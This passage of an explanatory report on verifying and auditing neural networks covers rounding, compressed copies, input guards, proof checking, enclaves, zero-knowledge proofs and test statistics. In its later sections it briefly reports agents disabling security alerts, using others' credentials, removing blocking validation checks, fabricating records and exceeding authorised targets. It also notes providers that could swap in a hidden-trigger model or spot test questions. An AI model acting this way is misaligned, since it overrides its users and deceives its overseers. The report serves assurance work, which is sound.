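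The toy score easily meets this condition. If the lender records incomes and debts in whole euros up to 100,000, no unit's total exceeds 400,000 steps, so the program computes exactly the function in the proof. The lender could not safely switch to half precision to save memory, because that format would round an income of 50,001 euros to 50,016, and an income of 70,000 would exceed the largest number it can represent.

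The exactness proof also depends on settings, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues list several common ones that invalidate it, including automatic conversion to 16 bits and some fast algorithms for image networks. An assessor should therefore ask for a record of the number format, library, hardware and batch size (how many inputs the system processes at once). If the order of operations is fixed and known, range propagation can follow the same order and cover the rounding too, according to Szász and colleagues. *TAO* reports that making large systems reproducible in this way slows them down and takes engineering effort.

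The proof that the toy score never falls as income rises is unusually robust to rounding. If a is at most b, the rounded a is at most the rounded b, so every step of the proof still holds as long as the computer uses the same order of operations for both applicants and no number grows too large for the number format. A proof that relies on two large terms nearly cancelling out could fail after rounding.

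### Compressed copies

Developers often compress a network after training so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The most common method is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. In a 4-bit copy, each weight in a small group can take only 16 values. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) describes a network that must output at least 2.7. For one input, the exact network outputs 2.745, but a quantised version outputs less than 2.7.

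A proof about the original network does not cover its quantised copy, and a provider cannot get a valid proof for the copy by rerunning the same tool on it. According to *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020), verification methods developed for standard networks are not sound for quantised ones, which need specialised methods that model their lower-precision arithmetic.

Reducing a language model's numerical precision can also change its behaviour. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their lower-precision copies. Among the standard 4-bit copies, one complied with harmful requests more often than its original in one kind of test, and another complied less often in a different kind. The third showed no significant change, nor did any of the 8-bit copies. Another 4-bit format did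 not change the compliance of either affected model. Kaya concludes that neither the number of bits nor how well a copy predicts text shows whether its refusals have changed, so each copy has to be compared with its original.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, reached a similar conclusion after testing 45 compressed versions of six models. In nine of the versions, a measure of text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Both studies used language models to judge the replies. The models tested had at most about 7 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to larger systems. Still, a provider who checks only that a compressed model writes as well as before could miss a serious drop in its refusal rate.

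### Guarantees that survive a small change in the weights

When the weights change by a known amount, a provider can sometimes adjust an old guarantee instead of starting again. Suppose retraining lowers the first income weight in the toy score from 2 to 1.9. For incomes and debts between 0 and 100, the first unit's output changes by at most 0.1·100 = 10, and the score by at most half of that. The effect on each guarantee is different:

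- The score was between 0 and 200. It now lies between −5 and 205, even without a new analysis.
- Every applicant who scored 30 or more is still above the cut-off of 25.
- The norm of the first layer rises by at most 0.1, so the bound on the slope rises from 4.05 to at most 4.16.
- The score still never falls as income rises, because 1.9 is positive.

The last guarantee would still hold after any change that leaves the signs of the weights alone. Quantisation usually rounds each weight to the nearest permitted value, and if zero is one of these values, no weight can change sign. A lender with a sign-based proof could therefore compress the network this way and keep its monotonicity. If a solver had proved monotonicity for a network with mixed signs, the lender would have to run the solver again.

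*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) proves a more general bound on the change in output for one specially built network. The bound multiplies the change in each weight by a limit on how strongly that weight can affect the output, then sums the results. A classifier that picks the highest output needs a margin twice as large as the possible change, because the highest output may fall while the next highest rises. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this reasoning to transfer a robustness proof from a pruned network, which has fewer weights, back to the original.

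Such worst-case limits soon become too loose in deep networks. *SimCert* (2026) describes methods that pass ranges through the original and compressed networks together and track the difference at each layer. Because the two sets of weights are similar, this gives tighter limits than analysing each network separately. *MUC-G4* (2025) speeds up the solver's search on the compressed network by reusing results from its search on the original, although some of the original cases may no longer apply.

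Fine-tuning, which continues training on new data, also raises the problem of whether to believe the developer about what changed. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, propose cryptographic proofs that a new model differs from an approved one only within a declared limit, without revealing the weights. The limit may apply to the overall size of the change, its rank (a measure of its complexity) or the number of weights affected. They point out that limiting the change in weights does not guarantee good behaviour. In the toy score, for example, a developer could truthfully prove that only one weight had changed after changing the 0.5 on the first unit's output to −0.5. With that change, at a debt of 20, the score falls from 0 to −50 as income rises from 10 to 60.

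Their test for the overall size of a change also fails to guarantee the bound in their theorem. The test adds up all the changes in the weights with random plus and minus signs and repeats this several times. The model passes if every total is small enough. With a declared limit of 1 and a 1 per cent chance of error, their formulas require 19 totals of at most 4.06 each, and the size of the change should then be at most 1.34 according to the theorem. But if one weight changes by 4 and the rest stay the same, every total is 4 or −4, so the model passes even though the change is about three times the theorem's bound.

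Weights can also change by accident. A memory fault that flips the sign bit of the 0.5 would do the same damage as the deliberate change. A proof could cover every set of weights within narrow ranges, but *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that this makes verification harder. Ordinary verification treats the weights as known constants. If the weights can vary, the calculation multiplies unknown weights by unknown values, and in the worst case the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers. This holds even for networks without ReLU units, which are otherwise easy to verify. It is usually more practical to use memory that detects errors and to compare the loaded weights regularly with the certified ones.

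### Keeping inputs inside the proved domain

Many of the networks in *Spec2Weights* are proved to give the exact answer for every input in a stated domain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that the networks fail silently outside that domain, returning an ordinary-looking answer without an error message. For each of the four networks in the table, the paper suggests a guard, which is a check in the surrounding software that stops or flags unsuitable cases. Three of the four are proved exact, while the tax network is proved only to be within $1.90 of the correct tax.

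| Network | Limit of the guarantee | What happens beyond it | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | Real dates from 1600 to 2399 | It outputs some weekday | Validate the date |
| US income tax for 2024 | Incomes up to $2 million | The error grows | Flag higher incomes |
| Shortest route | Distances up to 4,096 | It outputs 4,096 | Flag every output of 4,096 |
| Gene finder | The letters A, C, G and T | It classes other letters as outside a gene | Check the letters |

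The route network passed every test on maps with up to 200 points, but it is wrong whenever the distance is 4,097 or more. The provider knows where to put the guard only because the proof established this limit.

For the toy score, the guard would reject incomes or debts outside the range 0 to 100. It has to check the values that reach the network, after any conversion of units. The system also needs a safe way to handle rejected cases, such as sending them to a loan officer. An assessor can test this by submitting values just inside and just outside each limit.

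A guard can use only the information the system has. It would catch a clerk who typed 40,000 instead of 40, but not one who typed 4 instead of 40. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives a mathematical account of when an AI system may rely on the information it holds. It defines a sound guard as one that accepts a case only if every situation consistent with the guard's observations is acceptable. For example, suppose the lender's policy excludes unused credit-card limits from debt, but the software receives only a total of 45, which may include them. A sound guard has to reject the application unless it can obtain a breakdown of the debt.

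Guards are much harder to build for images. Software can easily confirm that every pixel value is between 0 and 255, but this does not establish that the picture shows a face in good light. A second network could flag unusual pictures, but it would make errors of its own. If the provider has proved robustness only in certain regions, as Grese and Pasareanu suggest, the software can at least check whether a new image falls inside one.

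The specification can also be out of date even when the input is within the domain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that the same methods would certify an outdated tax schedule as readily as a current one. A network proved correct for the 2024 schedule would give wrong answers for 2026, and checking that the income is within the domain would not reveal the error. Someone who knows the current rules has to review the specification, preferably at fixed intervals.

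### Into the network and out again

A neural network takes a list of numbers and returns another list. An encoder turns a form, photograph or sentence into the input list, and a decoder turns the output list into a decision. A proof about the network's weights does not cover the encoder or the decoder.

Suppose the lender's encoder swaps income and debt. An applicant with an income of 20 and a debt of 60 then gets a score of 50, which is the score for an income of 60 and a debt of 20. If the applicant's income rises to 30, the network receives it as a debt of 30, and the score falls to 45. The monotonicity theorem is still true of the network, but the system lowers the score when income rises, which the theorem was meant to rule out. Range checks do not catch the swap, because all these numbers are within the domain.

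Errors in the decoder can be just as simple. In the first version of the day-of-week network, one wrong constant shifted every answer by a day, and the certification procedure caught the mistake. If the weights were right but the decoder's list of days started on Monday instead of Sunday, users would see a similar error, but the proof would still pass. The lender could make a smaller mistake by approving only scores above 25 when its policy is to approve scores of 25 or more.

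The best check is to send cases with known answers through the whole system, from the original form to the final decision. Some cases should have different values for income and debt, so that the test can reveal whether the two were swapped, and some should score at the cut-off. Encoders and decoders this simple are ordinary code, so the provider can also test them exhaustively or prove them correct. Language systems are harder to check because the encoder may itself be a large network, as with the sentence classifiers in the verification competition.

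### Prompts, sampling and memory

A chatbot's developer usually puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's question. These instructions are part of the model's input and can affect its reply, so evidence gathered with one system prompt may not apply to another.

The model also only gives a probability for each possible next token, and separate software picks one. A setting called temperature determines how strongly this software favours likely tokens. Suppose a provider could prove that, at temperature 1, the probability of a certain dangerous token never exceeds one in a million. Even if every step reached that limit, the token would appear in only about one in a thousand replies of 1,000 tokens. Raising the temperature to 2 leaves the weights and the proof unchanged, but it replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results. If almost all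 the remaining probability is on one other token, the limit rises to about one in a thousand per step, and the dangerous token could appear in about 63 per cent of replies of the same length.

An AI agent, which carries out tasks by using other software, may also take stored notes, retrieved documents and tool results as inputs, and these can be wrong or out of date. Alglave and Cousot give the example of an agent that helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field, but the record stays in the agent's memory. If the agent submits the new draft because of the old check, the error comes from how the system uses its records, and it could happen with any model.

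One proposal is that before each action, the surrounding software should check that reliable sources support the claim the agent relies on, that the evidence is still current, that the agent has permission, and that the action's effect is acceptable. A system with such checks provably follows its policy if the checks are strict enough and its logs are accurate. The developer still has to supply the policy and the facts. The checks can block the agent's own actions, but not changes that users or others make.

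The same model output can have very different effects depending on the system's permissions. If a model writes a command to delete a folder, the command has no effect when the software only displays it, but deletes the folder when the software runs it with administrator rights. An assessor should ask for a list of every tool and account the agent can use, and check that the software blocks requests for anything else.

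### Isolation

Developers often test agents in an environment meant to isolate them from each other and from outside systems. Suppose a developer runs several hundred agents in a cybersecurity test, but a folder they can all write to lets them exchange messages, and a mistake in the network settings lets them attack another company's servers.

No proof about the agents' weights could reveal either weakness. Whether an agent can reach another agent or an outside company depends on network connections, passwords, shared storage and flaws in the software that controls them. The weights are the same whether or not the computer is connected to the internet. In principle, a proof could show that a model never tries to use a connection, but no current method comes close to proving this for a general language model.

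The people who run the infrastructure therefore have to check isolation directly. They can try to open connections from inside the environment, look for places where two agents can both read and write, and remove every password the task does not need. They should also keep logs that the agents cannot alter, and repeat the checks whenever the configuration changes. Passing these checks is weaker evidence than a proof, because a security team trying to break out may miss a route, but the checks examine the deployed system itself.

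### Who should check each assumption

Responsibility is often divided, because one company may train the model, another compress it and a third run it. The last column names the party best placed to make each check. An assessor can then ask that party for its records and repeat some of the checks.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Check | Who should make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer's arithmetic matches the proof | Rounding or a different order of operations changes a decision | A proof that includes rounding, for recorded hardware and settings | The provider, with whoever hosts the model |
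| The weights are the certified ones | Someone compresses or fine-tunes the model, or memory fails | Comparison with the certified weights; a new or adjusted proof and new tests after a change | Whoever changes or loads the model |
| The specification expresses the current requirement | A rule changes, or the formula leaves something out | Regular review by someone who knows the rules | The provider's legal or subject experts |
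| Inputs stay within the proved domain | The network gives a wrong answer without warning | A guard on the converted values, with tests at its limits | The provider |
| The encoder and decoder are correct | Columns, units or labels are mixed up | Known cases sent through the whole system | The provider, with whoever supplies the data |
| Prompts and sampling settings match those assessed | An update changes the replies | A record of every version, with new tests after a change | Whoever configures the model |
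| Stored and retrieved information is current | The agent acts on an old check | A fresh check just before each action | The developer of the agent software |
| Access rights and isolation work as intended | An agent reaches other agents or outside systems | Attempts to break out, minimal permissions and protected logs | Whoever runs the infrastructure |

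## How can an auditor check the certificate and the identity of the model?

A certificate is only useful to an assessor who can confirm that the proof is correct and that it concerns the network in use. To check the proof, the assessor needs the specification, the weights or a commitment to them (a cryptographic value that fixes the weights without revealing them), the proof, and a trustworthy way to check it. The toy credit score has a one-line specification and six weights, and the assessor can check the signs along its four paths by hand. But when a solver has searched thousands of cases, the provider may be able to show only the solver's one-word answer.

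### Checking a solver's answer

An auditor can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof that no counterexample exists is longer, but it can be much easier to check than to find.

A solver can prove the earlier claim that no toy score exceeds 200 when income and debt lie between 0 and 100 by splitting it into four cases. With both units on, a counterexample would need 2·income − 3.5·debt to exceed 200. The proof for this case is two multipliers, 2 and 3.5. The checker multiplies income ≤ 100 by 2 and debt ≥ 0 by 3.5, then combines the results into 2·income − 3.5·debt ≤ 200, which rules out a counterexample. The multipliers are 1 and 0.5 with only the first unit on, and 1 and 3 with only the second on. With both off, the score is 0. Farkas's lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

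*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how the verifier Marabou writes its proofs as a tree of such cases. The checker first confirms that the constraints at the root match the original query, then checks every step in the tree without using division. An assessor should generate the original query from the weights and the specification, because a valid proof about the wrong network would also pass.

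Proofs can become very large. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), their size depends heavily on the number of cases, which can grow exponentially with the number of units.

The checker must also be trustworthy. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues that the approach works only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and gives strong guarantees. Marabou's checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect it too. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved the mathematics behind it, including Farkas's lemma (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2024).

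If the checker rejects a proof, the property may still be true, because the solver may have reached the right answer but written a faulty proof. The provider can then try to replace the faulty branch with a proof from another solver.

### Wrong answers from verification tools

Most verification tools are too complex for anyone to prove correct, and they make mistakes. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks and planted 206 counterexamples that strong attacks could not find. Any tool that reported a property as proved despite a planted counterexample had to be wrong. This test exposed bugs in the well-known verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou.

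α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake because both relied on a software library called auto_LiRPA. For layers that average neighbouring values, the library assumed that the averaging windows lie side by side, and it silently produced wrong bounds when they did not. An assessor who ran both tools as a cross-check could have seen them agree on a false result. The developers have fixed this bug. Marabou claimed to have proved at least 90 per cent of the false properties of two small transformers. Its developers suspect a problem with an outside solver it used, but they had not found the exact cause.

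In the 2026 verification competition, tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results for eight of the 13 tools. α,β-CROWN and CORA had one each, NeuralSAT had 94 and Agate had 955. These figures include missing or invalid counterexamples, so not all of them were false proofs. Agate's developer, for example, reports that a last-minute bug made the tool's counterexamples invalid.

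The figures can also leave out false proofs. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Some tools answer "proved" without having a proof. SobolBox got credit for 204 such answers, although it only samples the network and searches for extreme outputs. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV, which came fifth, can use a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. An assessor should therefore ask which tool and which method produced an answer.

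The runner-up, vibecheck, solved 3,108 of 3,373 problems, with no incorrect results listed. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Few assessors could review a program like this line by line, but they would not need to if it produced proofs that a small checker could confirm. The organisers' longer-term goal is to require such proofs.

### Supervised access

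This kind of checker needs the weights, but the provider may want to keep them secret, and a notified body can demand them only as a last resort. The simplest compromise is for the assessor to run the checker on a computer at the provider's site and take away only the result and a way to identify the weights.

The model stays on hardware that can already run it, so only the verification tool limits its size. The cost is mainly staff time and computation. However, the assessor has to trust the provider's computer, which a dishonest provider could have altered to display "verified" whatever the result. The assessor can avoid this by bringing a computer and letting the provider wipe it afterwards. The provider could still load a different network for the visit. The provider also has to trust the assessor, who could easily memorise the six weights of the toy score.

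Such access is still rare. Seth and Sankarapu judge that under the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025, outside evaluators, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute, routinely had only behavioural access, meaning they could query the models but not inspect the weights.

### Secure enclaves

An enclave is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it or interfere with it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to run an audit when the provider and the auditor do not trust each other. It relies on cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. Changing a file changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. The audit has four steps:

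- The enclave's chip signs a hash of the software it has loaded. Both parties check the signature and compare the hash with that of the software they agreed on.
- The provider sends the model and the auditor sends the test code and data, all encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
- The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
- The chip signs a statement that links the result to hashes of the model, code and data, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

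Schnabl and colleagues tested the system by running ordinary benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and found that the overhead was substantial. An auditor could load a proof checker instead of the benchmarks, and the overhead would hardly matter for a network as small as the lender's.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave using four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
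| Four processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics chip, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave therefore cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of cores without one, and about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper gives 21.7 for the second figure, but that is the ratio between the cores without an enclave and the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with graphics chips that support enclaves, although at the time a model had to fit on one such chip.

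The prototype could hold only a 4-bit copy of the model. The copy answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the 16-bit version on the graphics chip. The system lets a provider audit a compressed copy and then serve the full model, because the copy approximates the full model. Since compression can change how often a model refuses harmful requests, an assessor should accept the audit result only as evidence about the copy.

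Both parties also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Repeating the audit on chips from different manufacturers makes a false result less likely but increases the risk of a leak, because one broken enclave is enough to expose the weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince anyone that a statement about its weights is true, without revealing the weights or relying on special hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which prevents it from swapping them later. It then proves that it carried out each step of the verification correctly on those weights.

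*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the method that puts straight lines above and below each unit's output. The provider searches for good lines in the usual way and then proves only that they are valid. The upper line in the earlier example, 0.5h + 1, meets the ReLU at both ends of the range from −2 to 2. Because a ReLU never bends downwards, it cannot rise above the line in between, so checking those two points is enough to show that the line is valid across the whole range. For smooth, S-shaped units, four points are enough.

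Their largest networks have 2.9 million parameters and classify handwritten digits. For one of them, proving robustness around a single image took 226 seconds on one processor core, and checking the proof took about 10 seconds. The same calculation without secrecy took 0.44 seconds. Proofs for 10,000 images would take one core about 26 days.

These times come from versions of the cryptographic methods that do not hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues estimate that hiding them would multiply the proving time by a small constant. The proof covers a rounded version of the network, and they checked the effect of the rounding only by experiment. The proof also reveals the architecture, though not the weights.

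A guarantee for every input may be easier to prove this way than one about a single image. To prove that the toy score never falls as income rises, the lender would only have to show that the four weights on the income paths are positive. Zhong and colleagues already use proofs that a hidden number lies within a given range, and such a proof would be enough here.

For language models, zero-knowledge proofs mostly concern particular computations, such as whether a committed model produced a certain output. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes proofs that committed weights reach a claimed value on stated evaluation texts. An assessor could use such a proof to confirm a test result without seeing the model, but not to confirm that a property holds for every prompt.

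Even proofs about single outputs are slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured the zkLLM system on Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Proving one run of the model took 388 seconds, and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. *DiFR* (2025) reports a proving time of 803 seconds per run for a model with 13 billion parameters. The model has to run once for each token, so at that rate proving a reply of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days.

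Memory can also be a limit. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's layers one at a time, but still needed more than 128 GB for a single attention layer that handles 512 numbers per token. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) claims to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with proofs whose size and checking time don't depend on the size of the model. This helps the assessor, but the provider still has to do more work for a larger model.

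*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a much faster method, in which the provider commits to all the values in a computation and then reveals those along one path through the network. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds. But the method reveals the weights on that path, and the assessor may miss errors elsewhere.

With full zero-knowledge proofs, the assessor no longer has to trust the provider's computer or a chip manufacturer, but it must trust the cryptographic assumptions and the program that checks the proof. It must also check that the statement proved is the one that matters.

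### Is this the model in use?

A certificate can identify its network by a hash of the weights. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash and compare the two. However, the hash changes if someone reorders the units or saves the file in another format, so a mismatch does not prove that the network behaves differently. A plain hash can also reveal the weights of a small network. If each of the toy score's six weights is a multiple of 0.5 between −5 and 5, there are about 86 million combinations, and a computer can quickly hash them all to find the match. The lender can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

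A hash alone does not show who approved the file, so the provider can sign the hash together with a version number and a date. Customers can then confirm that a download is an official release. The signature does not protect them if someone steals the signing key, or if a server loads an older release that also has a valid signature. Neither a hash nor a signature shows what a remote server is running.

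Remote attestation, the chip's signed statement about what an enclave has loaded, can show which model the enclave is running. In the system of Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave refuses to start if the model's hash differs from the one in the public log. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result. These statements cover only replies from the enclave, so a provider could run a different model on an ordinary computer for customers who never check them. They also do not show that the audit was done well.

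An assessor who can only send queries has to compare the answers with those of a trusted copy of the certified model. Suppose the certified model answers yes to a question 60 per cent of the time, and a substitute does so 50 per cent of the time. Telling them apart with a 5 per cent risk of mistaking either one for the other takes about 270 answers. If the rates differ by only one percentage point, it takes about 26,000. The assessor needs far fewer answers if the provider discloses the random numbers it used to pick tokens, because the trusted copy should then produce the same text, apart from small differences that rounding can cause.

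Such tests are unlikely to reveal a substitute that differs only when a rare trigger appears, like the debt of 17.37 that makes the toy score spike. A provider could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the certified model.

The assessor can prevent this by checking real decisions afterwards. Every evening, the lender could commit to a log of its applications and scores. The assessor would then pick 300 applications at random and recompute their scores with the certified network. If another network had produced different scores for 1 per cent of the applicants, the assessor would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The lender could still leave decisions out of the log, unless applicants receive signed receipts that the assessor can compare with it.

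## What must behavioural testing still supply?

Suppose an assessor has checked the monotonicity proof for the toy credit score and confirmed that the lender runs the proved network. The assessor then knows that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, but not whether approved applicants will repay or whether loan officers notice when a score is wrong. To find that out, someone has to run the system on real cases and judge the results.

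### Is the specification right?

A proof takes its specification as given. To check whether a specification is strict enough, the lender can deliberately build some bad scoring networks and see whether the specification rules them out. The network that gives everyone 7 points satisfies both of the lender's proved rules, about income and debt, and so does one that ignores debt and returns the income as the score. The lender would want neither, so it needs more rules, or tests that cover what the rules leave out.

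A rule can also be wrong about people. Suppose past records show that, at the same income, borrowers with no debt missed more payments than borrowers with a small debt, perhaps because many of them had never had to repay anything before. A rule that the score never rises with debt would then prevent the network from scoring the small-debt group higher. A solver would not detect this error, because it only checks that the network satisfies the rule. The lender can detect it by comparing the rule with repayment records. It can also ask loan officers to rank pairs of invented applicants and investigate any disagreement with the rule.

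Instructions to language models can go wrong in the same way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a post from December 2026, describes an agent whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. A proof that the agent never sends a Slack message would have remained valid even though the agent disabled the alerts.

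### Borrowers, loan officers and unexpected behaviour

To measure accuracy, the lender needs repayment records from people like its future applicants. Its own records are incomplete because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could fill this gap by approving a small random share of applicants below the cut-off and tracking their repayments.

A proof also covers only the behaviour that someone thought to specify. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It also uses AI agents as auditors, which repeatedly change a task to provoke bad behaviour. According to OpenAI, the auditors found models that used other people's credentials, removed validation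 checks that blocked them, and fabricated replacement records without telling the user. These findings do not show how often such behaviour occurs, because the auditors were trying to provoke it.

The people who oversee a system need testing too. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) points out that people who oversee fast automated systems are prone to automation bias, a tendency to accept the machine's output. The lender could add 100 applications with deliberately wrong scores to its officers' normal work. If the officers corrected only 30 of them, the assessor should not count human review as a reliable safeguard.

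Applicants may also change their behaviour once they learn how the score works. Some might move a debt to a partner's account on the day they apply. The network would stay the same, but low debt would no longer predict repayment as well. The lender cannot observe this before release because nobody is reacting to the score yet.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent trials show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3/n, this chance is about e⁻³, or 5 per cent. A system with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore pass all n trials less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no failures.

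| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500,000 | 1 in 167,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

To support a claim of fewer than one failure in a million, the lender needs about three million trials without a failure. At 1,000 applications a day, those trials would take more than eight years. If a single failure occurs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the lender needs about 4.7 million trials instead.

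The bound holds only under these conditions:

- The cases are a random sample of those the system will meet. If a group makes up 1 per cent of applicants, 3,000 random trials include only about 30 of its members, so the failure rate for that group could still be almost 10 per cent.
- The trials are independent. Running 1,000 applications in 3,000 slightly different versions each gives three million runs, but may reveal little more than the original 1,000.
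- The tester recognises every failure.
- The provider does not choose the version after seeing the results. If it tests 20 versions that each have a failure rate of 3/n, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent.

Published results of zero need the same care. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0 per cent of the time. If Astra's result came from 100 trials, for example, its true rate on such tasks could still be 3 per cent. Its rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower because the test tasks are not a random sample of users' tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that observing no failures does not establish reliability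 across settings.

The same document describes a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, which should resemble real use more closely. But a kind of failure that never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks could still occur as often as once in 18,000 tasks.

A proof can make each test more informative. The applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 20 scores 30 and gets a loan. Since the lender has proved that the score never falls when income rises or debt falls, this one test shows that the network also approves everyone with a higher income and a lower debt. If incomes and debts range from 0 to 100, these applicants make up 12 per cent of the domain.

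### A certificate based on sampling

Levy and Perl propose a way to turn tests into a formal certificate. They separate deciding how much risk is acceptable from measuring the risk.

In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate. With advice from developers and specialist regulators, it also defines the changes to an input that the system must withstand. Levy and Perl compare setting the failure rate to setting a speed limit, which implies accepting some accidents. No major jurisdiction has set such failure rates for AI, and the EU AI Act lets providers choose their test thresholds.

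In the second stage, the developer estimates the failure rate with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. Levy and Perl's example is a car that brakes when its camera detects a pedestrian:

- The developer draws a random sample of images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian.
- RoMA makes many randomly altered copies of each image, for example with glare or a scratched lens. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer.
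- A statistical test checks whether these confidence values follow a bell curve. If they do not, RoMA transforms them and tests them again.
- RoMA uses the fitted curve to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would be high enough to cause an error.
- gRoMA averages the results over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is no higher than the authority's limit.

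The method needs no access to the weights, so an outside body can repeat it on any system it can query. After an update, the developer samples the new version and checks the results against the same limit.

The calculation depends heavily on the bell curve. Suppose the confidence in a wrong answer averages 0.2 over 1,000 altered copies, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the network makes an error once that confidence exceeds 0.5. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and a bell curve puts only about one value in a billion beyond it. But testing 1,000 copies without finding an error rules out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. The one-in-a-billion figure holds only if the bell curve still fits far beyond any value in the sample, which a test on that sample cannot confirm.

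If the values do not fit the curve, the developer can narrow the range of changes until the values fit, or try every possible change. Levy and Perl report that the values often fail the test when a language model's input contains random typing errors. In one such experiment, RoMA's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true figures, but Levy and Perl say that such a result cannot support a formal certificate.

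gRoMA's margin for sampling error also makes very low failure rates hard to demonstrate. gRoMA calculates the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For their braking example, Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. Showing a failure rate of one in a billion with 99 per cent confidence would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images using this inequality, even if the estimated rate were zero. Simply counting failures would take about 4.6 billion trials, all without a failure. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

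The sampling also measures failures per altered image, while the limit is per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so someone has to work out how errors on single images lead to a failure to brake. The sample contains only images that the network already gets right, so a detector that misses one pedestrian in ten under normal conditions could still pass. The developer would need a separate accuracy test to detect those misses.

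### How the certificate compares with a proof

| | Proof from the weights | Certificate from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Every input in the stated region | Random changes to a sample of inputs |
| Access to the model | The weights, or a secure way to check the proof | Queries only |
| Rare exceptions | A sound proof excludes them | Sampling can miss them |
| Deliberate attacks | Covered if they stay within the region | Not covered |
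| Large models | Often impossible | Possible, if the statistical assumptions hold |
| After retraining | Needs a new proof | Needs new samples |

Levy and Perl cite a comparison on small collision-avoidance networks, where an exact method could calculate the true failure rates. RoMA's estimates were within 1 per cent of the true rates and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and ran out of time on slightly larger networks. This is good evidence for using RoMA to estimate common failures, but accuracy to within 1 per cent does not support a claim about one failure in a billion.

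In the 2026 verification competition, a tool proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights, although each proof covered only changes to one image. Levy and Perl are therefore too pessimistic when they write that formal verification is intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. A developer could prove that small pixel changes don't alter how the network classifies particular images, and use sampling to test the effects of glare and scratches that nobody can specify exactly enough for a solver.

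### Rare triggers and changed conditions

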